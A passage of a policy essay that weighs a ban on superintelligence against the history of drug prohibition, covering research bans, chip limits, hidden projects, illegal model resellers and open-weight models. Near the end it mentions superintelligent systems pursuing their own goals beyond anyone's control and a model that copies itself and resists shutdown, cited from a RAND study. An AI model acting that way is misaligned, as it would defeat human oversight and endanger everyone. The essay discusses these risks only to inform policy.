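This is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into more efficient algorithms. In *Why a research ban*, on the same website, they argue that making it illegal to publish such work would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest. They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking in private, that some might form an underground network to share results, and that people could study existing models for clues to better methods.

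The 99.9% is a guess, but there are reasons to expect a research ban to have a large effect. Most AI researchers depend on salaries, publication and expensive experiments, and an underground network could offer little of these. If the most important improvements work best at large scale, a group with eight chips might not be able to tell whether its idea was any good. If a research ban reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the time until a 100,000-chip run fits on eight chips would rise from 8.6 years to 23.

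Barnett argues that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Tadepalli modelled whether such systems could keep speeding up AI progress with no additional chips or people, and found that they could in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because the data are too poor, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a limit on hardware would be enough on its own.

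These measures would have considerable drawbacks. Barnett suggests that governments might have to keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work, and notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, impose losses on industry and financial markets, end the American lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They think the danger of superintelligence justifies all of this. Research on efficiency also helps harmless AI run more cheaply and use less electricity, and it would often be hard to ban the dangerous uses of an idea without banning the harmless ones too.

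Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments* that a ban introduced now need not be very invasive, because developing advanced AI still takes an extraordinary number of chips and a great deal of electricity. They compare such a ban to controls on nuclear weapons technology, and warn that if research continues, a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years.

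They are right about the largest sites, but their own chip limit would be much harder to enforce. Eight H100s use about eight kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a hundred fit in a 12-metre container that looks like ordinary commercial equipment from outside. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and searches, much as drug police do, although tracking every new chip from the factory would make the inspectors' work easier. The nuclear comparison fits chips better than it fits research, because enriching uranium takes uranium and machines, whereas people can share an algorithm in conversation.

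### Preventing a product that does not yet exist

Caulkins and Reuter argued that enforcement is better at preventing a mass drug market than at shrinking one, though they had almost no direct evidence. A ban on superintelligence would come early by that standard, since nobody has built it and it has no users or established dealers. The few teams that could attempt it are also easy to identify. LSD is a partial precedent, because its supply collapsed after a few arrests.

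The industry that would build superintelligence already exists. Its companies have customers, investors, trained staff and millions of chips, and the research that might lead to superintelligence also improves the products they sell today. A new drug, by contrast, usually starts with a few users and suppliers whose business is worth little. A ban on frontier training would halt a large legal industry, as Prohibition did, even though superintelligence itself has never been sold.

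Success would also mean something different for a ban on AI development. A drug policy can succeed while thousands of people still use the drug, as long as it keeps use from spreading. Yudkowsky and Soares believe a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so for them a ban that prevented 99 projects out of 100 would have failed. People who fear less drastic harm would still have to consider that developers can copy a finished model. Having fewer projects would give people more time and leave fewer chances for something to go wrong, but the share of projects prevented would be a poor measure of safety.

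Fentanyl may be a better guide than LSD to how long early enforcement can work. Fentanyl outbreaks stayed small until simpler production methods spread online. Training a frontier model is still far harder than making fentanyl ever was, but an AI ban would also become harder to enforce if better algorithms let small groups train models that now require a data centre.

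## Whether a ban would create hidden and more dangerous AI projects

Opponents of an AI ban often predict that it would drive development underground and make it more dangerous. Poisoned liquor and fentanyl are good reasons to take this seriously. A ban would probably leave some hidden projects, which would probably be less careful than legal companies. But it would also stop many projects, so the total danger would rise only if each hidden project were several times as dangerous as a legal one. Drugs are an imperfect guide because people can copy a finished AI model indefinitely, and because many supporters of a ban fear a single disaster that would harm everyone.

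### Why opponents expect hidden projects

In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Daniel Castro (2025) argued that calls for a ban rest on speculation. He would rather governments monitored incidents and audited high-risk systems. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, an article about his case, adds that a ban would be unenforceable and would drive research underground or towards less trustworthy governments. On this view, superintelligence is a growing body of knowledge that a government could no more outlaw than mathematics. The critic in Mindplex expects the work to pass to rogue states, criminal organisations and terrorists using leaked code.

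Other opponents compare a ban to the war on drugs. Governments can easily regulate a few AI companies with huge data centres, much as they regulate large drug manufacturers, but they would struggle to find small groups around the world improving open-weight models. The trained parameters of these models are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run them. These opponents also expect a limit on chips to lead to more powerful software, for the same reason that drug bans favour compact drugs.

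A ban in one country would mostly move AI work abroad, where nobody would need to hide it. ITIF, whose president is Castro, makes this objection to an American bill of September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), and adds that the underlying risks would remain. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Barnett, whose employer campaigns for a halt, agrees that restraint has to be global, because a dangerous system built anywhere would threaten every country. Hidden projects become the main problem only under a ban that most major governments enforce.

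Governments could also hide projects of their own. Barnett notes that they might stockpile chips before a ban begins, or keep foreign inspectors out of military data centres and classified research programmes. Even a government with no secret programme would have trouble proving that it had none.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team, the AI Futures Project, tried to estimate this risk for Plan A, their proposal that the United States and China track AI chips and jointly limit how fast AI advances. *Introducing Plan A* describes the proposal as a wish list, not a prediction. The team gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win in its scenario, and concludes that trying would not be worthwhile. One reader objected that China could gain from the agreement even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would slow the United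 States. This is a good objection to the team's conclusion, but it does not affect the 10% estimate. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team admits to "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

### Who would buy illegal AI

An illegal trade could deal in chips, stolen models or finished services, and each would attract different customers.

Only people who train or run models themselves would want AI chips. A developer trying to reach the frontier would need thousands, so a black market in them would have few customers and very large orders. Smugglers already supply buyers like this in China.

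A stolen model is a file, and Barnett puts the largest open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Governments, rival developers and criminals might want a model that its owner had kept private. But a thief would struggle to make money from many customers, because each one could resell perfect copies. Suppose he offers a model to ten buyers for $10 million each. The first buyer can then offer it to the other nine for $5 million, and the second can undercut the first. Stolen models could therefore spread widely without creating a large criminal business. The thief would do better to sell once, at a high price, to a buyer who wants to keep the model secret.

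Most ordinary customers would want a finished service that answers their questions, and such services are already sold without authorisation. OpenAI does not offer its models directly in China, Russia or Iran, and many people elsewhere find official prices too high. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers that claim to provide such models more cheaply or without regional limits. The researchers found these services in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

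Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the more popular resellers by sending each one questions designed to reveal which model was answering. Of 24 connections, 11 failed this identity check and another three gave answers noticeably different from the official model's. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly through the official service but only about 37% through the three resellers. Identity checks can't prove that a reseller deliberately substituted a cheaper model, and these three resellers may not represent the rest. Still, like buyers of diluted cocaine, customers were paying for a product they couldn't inspect and often getting a worse one.

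These resellers depend on legal companies, which train the models and pay for the data centres. A ban on training would not give them anything new to sell. If it let people keep using existing models, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would, most customers would have little reason to go to an illegal seller unless that seller had a clearly better model. But if the seller advertised one, the authorities would learn that somebody had trained it illegally. A hidden developer would therefore probably use the model privately or sell it to a few trusted clients.

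### Whether the trade would be violent

Drug dealers fight because they compete for territory, hold cash and valuable goods, and can't go to court. An online AI service has no territory to defend. The resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied took payment electronically, often through personal accounts, and a cheated customer would usually lose only a small balance. Some customers might threaten a seller, but they would first have to find out who the seller was.

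Chips are a more likely cause of violence. A server can be worth over $1 million, which makes it a target for thieves, and under a ban its owner could not report the theft. Chinese resellers trade legally today, but they would lose legal protection too if China joined the ban. Even then, the trade would involve a modest number of large deals, so sellers would have less reason to fight over territory than drug dealers, who make thousands of small sales a day and depend on holding the places where they sell.

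Someone trying to steal a model might also threaten or bribe an employee who has access to it. That could be serious for the employee, but it would not produce the continuing fights over territory that raised homicide rates in Mexico. The harm that opponents fear comes mainly from what people might do with the models, so a murder rate would be a poor measure of it.

### Testing, publication and complaints

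A legal developer can hire outsiders to test a model before release. Once it is out, independent researchers can publish the faults they find, and employees can warn the public or a regulator at any stage. A hidden developer would risk exposure by allowing any of this, and an employee who reported a danger might also be confessing to a crime. The same lack of inspection made bootleg liquor dangerous. Castro's preferred measures, incident monitoring and audits, work only if auditors know a project exists.

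Legal AI projects can also be dangerous. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears that people could use it for hacking and terrorism, and OpenAI suspended the account of a future mass killer in Canada months before the attack but did not alert the police.

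But the government could stop Fable because it knew who had made it, and it let the model return once Anthropic had promised more safeguards. Doing the same with a hidden developer would be much harder. Even legal companies don't have to reveal everything now, though. Barnett warns that without better reporting rules, a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. He recommends compulsory reports on capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly inspectors stationed inside companies. If governments adopted these rules, hidden projects would compare even less well with legal ones than they do today.

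A hidden project would also have less compute and fewer staff, so its model would probably be less capable. A weak, poorly tested model may do less damage than a carefully tested frontier system that fails. This is little reassurance about a secret state programme, which might have plenty of chips and still admit no outside testers.

How much the lost safeguards matter depends on whether they would work on superintelligence. The Mindplex critic thinks a benevolent superintelligence could protect people from a malicious one, so he worries most about who builds it first. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* argues that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives outside anyone's control. If so, a well-intentioned company would be little safer than a criminal one, and the number of projects would matter more than who ran them.

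### Whether a limit on compute would speed up better methods

The iron law of prohibition predicts that smugglers will favour products that take up less space. A limit on compute should similarly reward methods that need fewer chips, and each improvement in those methods would make the limit easier to evade.

An earlier paper by Barnett, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), offers some support for this. It lists 36 improvements that went into two leading families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the hardware and total calculations that the original researchers used for each. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. The researchers who introduced the transformer used eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.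 Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow this research dramatically.

The result may not hold for long, because newer experiments are larger. The hardware used to develop the improvements Barnett studied roughly doubled in computing power each year. If that continues, developing a typical improvement in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, and an eight-chip limit would block far more research than it would have in the past. Some ideas need a lot of hardware even when they need few calculations. For example, developing a method for spreading training over many chips took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

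Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to confirm that an idea helps large models, so they understate how much computing the research took. But researchers with few chips would waste less, run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones sooner, so some of the excluded half might still have been possible.

Counting ideas doesn't show how much each one contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that most past gains came from two changes that help large models most. It suggests that much of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from growing compute, which let developers benefit from those changes. A small group might therefore discover a valuable method and still gain little from it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that the biggest gains depend on compute, but that enough other gains don't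 to make hardware controls insufficient on their own.

Companies also already have a strong reason to save compute, because a developer that spends billions of dollars a quarter on it gains a lot by cutting that bill by even a tenth. Opponents reply that the leading companies neglect some software ideas because buying more chips improves their models more reliably. Both could be true, and DeepSeek's work under American export controls does not settle how much scarcity adds to the existing incentive.

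How a ban affected work on saving compute would depend on whether it covered research as well as chips. Suppose that 1,000 people do AI research and 100 of them work mainly on saving compute. A limit on chips alone might push 300 more into this work, for a total of 400. If a ban also covered research and drove out 95% of the researchers, at most 50 people would be left to do it. In this example, a research ban could increase such work only if more than a tenth of the researchers remained. The drug-war comparison is therefore a much better argument against a limit on chips alone than against the wider ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

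Small groups could also avoid some research by training a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that this can bring the small model close to the larger one's performance. Distillation would help a hidden group copy existing abilities cheaply, but it would not be enough to go beyond them.

### Copied models and the open-weight lag

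Drug seizures raise prices because sellers have to replace what they lose, and users consume whatever gets through. Running an AI model does not use it up, and if police seize one copy, every other copy remains intact and replacing the lost one costs almost nothing.

Running a model is also much easier than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model can run on a cluster of only a few chips. If a ban failed to stop someone from training a dangerous model, it would therefore have to control far more computers, each of them small. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem, because training normally leaves copies on many chips as well as saved versions from earlier stages. Nobody yet has a reliable way to prove to another government that every copy is gone.

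Open-weight models make this problem immediate. In mid-2026 the Astral Codex Ten essay predicted that they would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models within 6 to 12 months if trends continued. Both models already existed, so the full lag between the best closed and open-weight models was somewhat longer. A lag measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another. But if the estimate is roughly right, a government that introduced a ban tomorrow would have no practical way to recall the publicly available models, which would be only about a year behind the frontier.

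Existing open-weight models would give hidden developers a starting point that the first bootleggers did not have. They could modify a published model's behaviour, remove its safeguards or write software that lets it work on long tasks, without repeating the original training run. This would not necessarily produce systems more capable than the best existing ones, since companies have been doing the same with better models and more chips.

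A ban could at least stop the supply of new open-weight models. According to the essay, the latest ones cost over $100 million to train, and most come from a few Chinese technology companies. A government could stop these companies much more easily than it could find everyone who had downloaded their models. The companies might even stop releasing models without a ban if training costs reached $10 billion, because few businesses would give away something so expensive.

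Plan A would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but would not involve searching people's computers for old ones. It would also require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that no single company or government could gain too much power. Yudkowsky and Soares would make publishing such research illegal. The disagreement reflects how much each plan relies on chip controls. Published methods mainly help other legal developers if governments know where almost all the chips are, but they also help hidden projects if many chips are missing.

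The American bill could also reach some models that are not yet dangerous. Its summary defines superintelligence to include any system that people could easily modify to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That could include open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can modify, depending on how a regulator interpreted "easily".

### Fewer projects and a single disaster

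Bad liquor mainly harms the person who drinks it. If a ban cuts drinking by 70% and each remaining drink is no more dangerous, it prevents about 70% of poisonings. Supporters of an AI ban fear that a single superintelligence would harm everyone, including people who never used it. If they are right, cutting the number of projects by 70% might only delay the disaster, because one of the remaining projects could still cause it.

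Suppose that every project able to attempt superintelligence has a constant 2% chance each year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The 2% figure is invented.

| Active projects | Chance of a disaster within a year | Chance within ten years | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18% | 87% | 5 years |
| 3 | 6% | 45% | 17 years |
| 1 | 2% | 18% | 50 years |

Cutting the number of projects from ten to three reduces the yearly danger by about two-thirds, but reduces the chance of a disaster within ten years by only about half. Over a long enough period, a disaster becomes nearly certain in every row. The delay could still be extremely valuable, because an extra twelve years might be enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe. If nobody used the time to make progress on safety, the ban would have to last indefinitely.

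The example also shows when a ban would increase the danger, as opponents claim. If three hidden projects replace ten legal ones, each must be more than about three times as dangerous as a legal project for the overall risk to rise. If one replaces ten, it must be more than ten times as dangerous. Nobody knows how dangerous a hidden project would be compared with a legal one. Secrecy and poor testing would make each hidden project more dangerous, while a shortage of chips would make it less so. Better algorithms could also raise the risk over time by making hidden projects more capable and allowing new ones to start.

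People who expect AI to cause smaller harms, such as a series of cyberattacks or frauds, should judge a ban more as they would judge a drug law. Preventing 70% of these harms would be a large success even if the rest continued. But a leaked model can be copied, so one leak could help many criminals. ITIF regards many of the most serious risks as speculative and points to benefits for medicine and productivity that a ban would sacrifice. Anyone who agrees has little reason to want a ban, whether or not it would create hidden projects.

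### Chip controls and liberty

Some opponents fear the enforcement of a ban more than the hidden projects. Whoever controlled the world's advanced chips would have great power, and a government could use it to silence critics or keep itself in office permanently. If the controls led to lasting tyranny, they could be as bad as the danger they were meant to prevent. These opponents also reject the comparison between AI chips and uranium, because the chips have a huge number of lawful uses while uranium has few apart from weapons and electricity. No known technical method can detect only the dangerous uses of chips while protecting everyone else's privacy.

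The Astral Codex Ten essay replies that governments would need to watch few sites. It compares chip controls with the rules for Xanax, a prescription sedative. Factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax register and accept inspections, and most other people barely notice. Cocaine prohibition, by contrast, led to no-knock raids, street searches and violent cartels. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and they belong to larger companies, so they should be easier to inspect. The essay guesses that, ranked by how burdensome their regulation is, the chip industry would move from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile. An expert consulted for the essay expected a bigger move, from the 20th percentile to the 95th.

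The controls would mostly not cover phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful training run spread across different locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A would tax consumer devices or require different chips in them if production roughly doubled from its current level.

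Xanax is a better comparison for Plan A than for a ban, because both Xanax and AI development under Plan A remain legal. Licensed producers have a business to protect and can report thefts to the police. A complete ban would be more like the ban on cocaine, because it would push anyone who kept working on AI outside the licensed system. A treaty that banned training new frontier models but let people run existing ones would fall between the two, and would keep many data centres legal and open to inspection.

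The If Anyone Builds It website responds to the fear of government power by pointing out that governments already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian. Yudkowsky and Soares also want treaties that stop governments themselves from building superintelligence. Such treaties would prevent a state from seizing the technology for its own use, but governments would still have the power that comes from deciding who may own chips.

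An agreement between rivals would also require much trust. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman notes that Plan A seeks declarations and equipment changes covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, although many of the systems needed to verify them don't yet exist. Governments would have to trust the inspectors and believe that the other side was not using inspections to spy. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites under them despite deep distrust.

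A ban would need much more surveillance if it started later. As long as training a frontier model takes a large data centre, inspectors can concentrate on a few large sites and the factories that supply them. Once a dangerous model was circulating, they would have to watch every cluster of a few chips that could run it. Barnett cites a RAND study of far more extreme measures, including an attempt to shut down the global internet, for stopping a model that could copy itself and resist being shut down.
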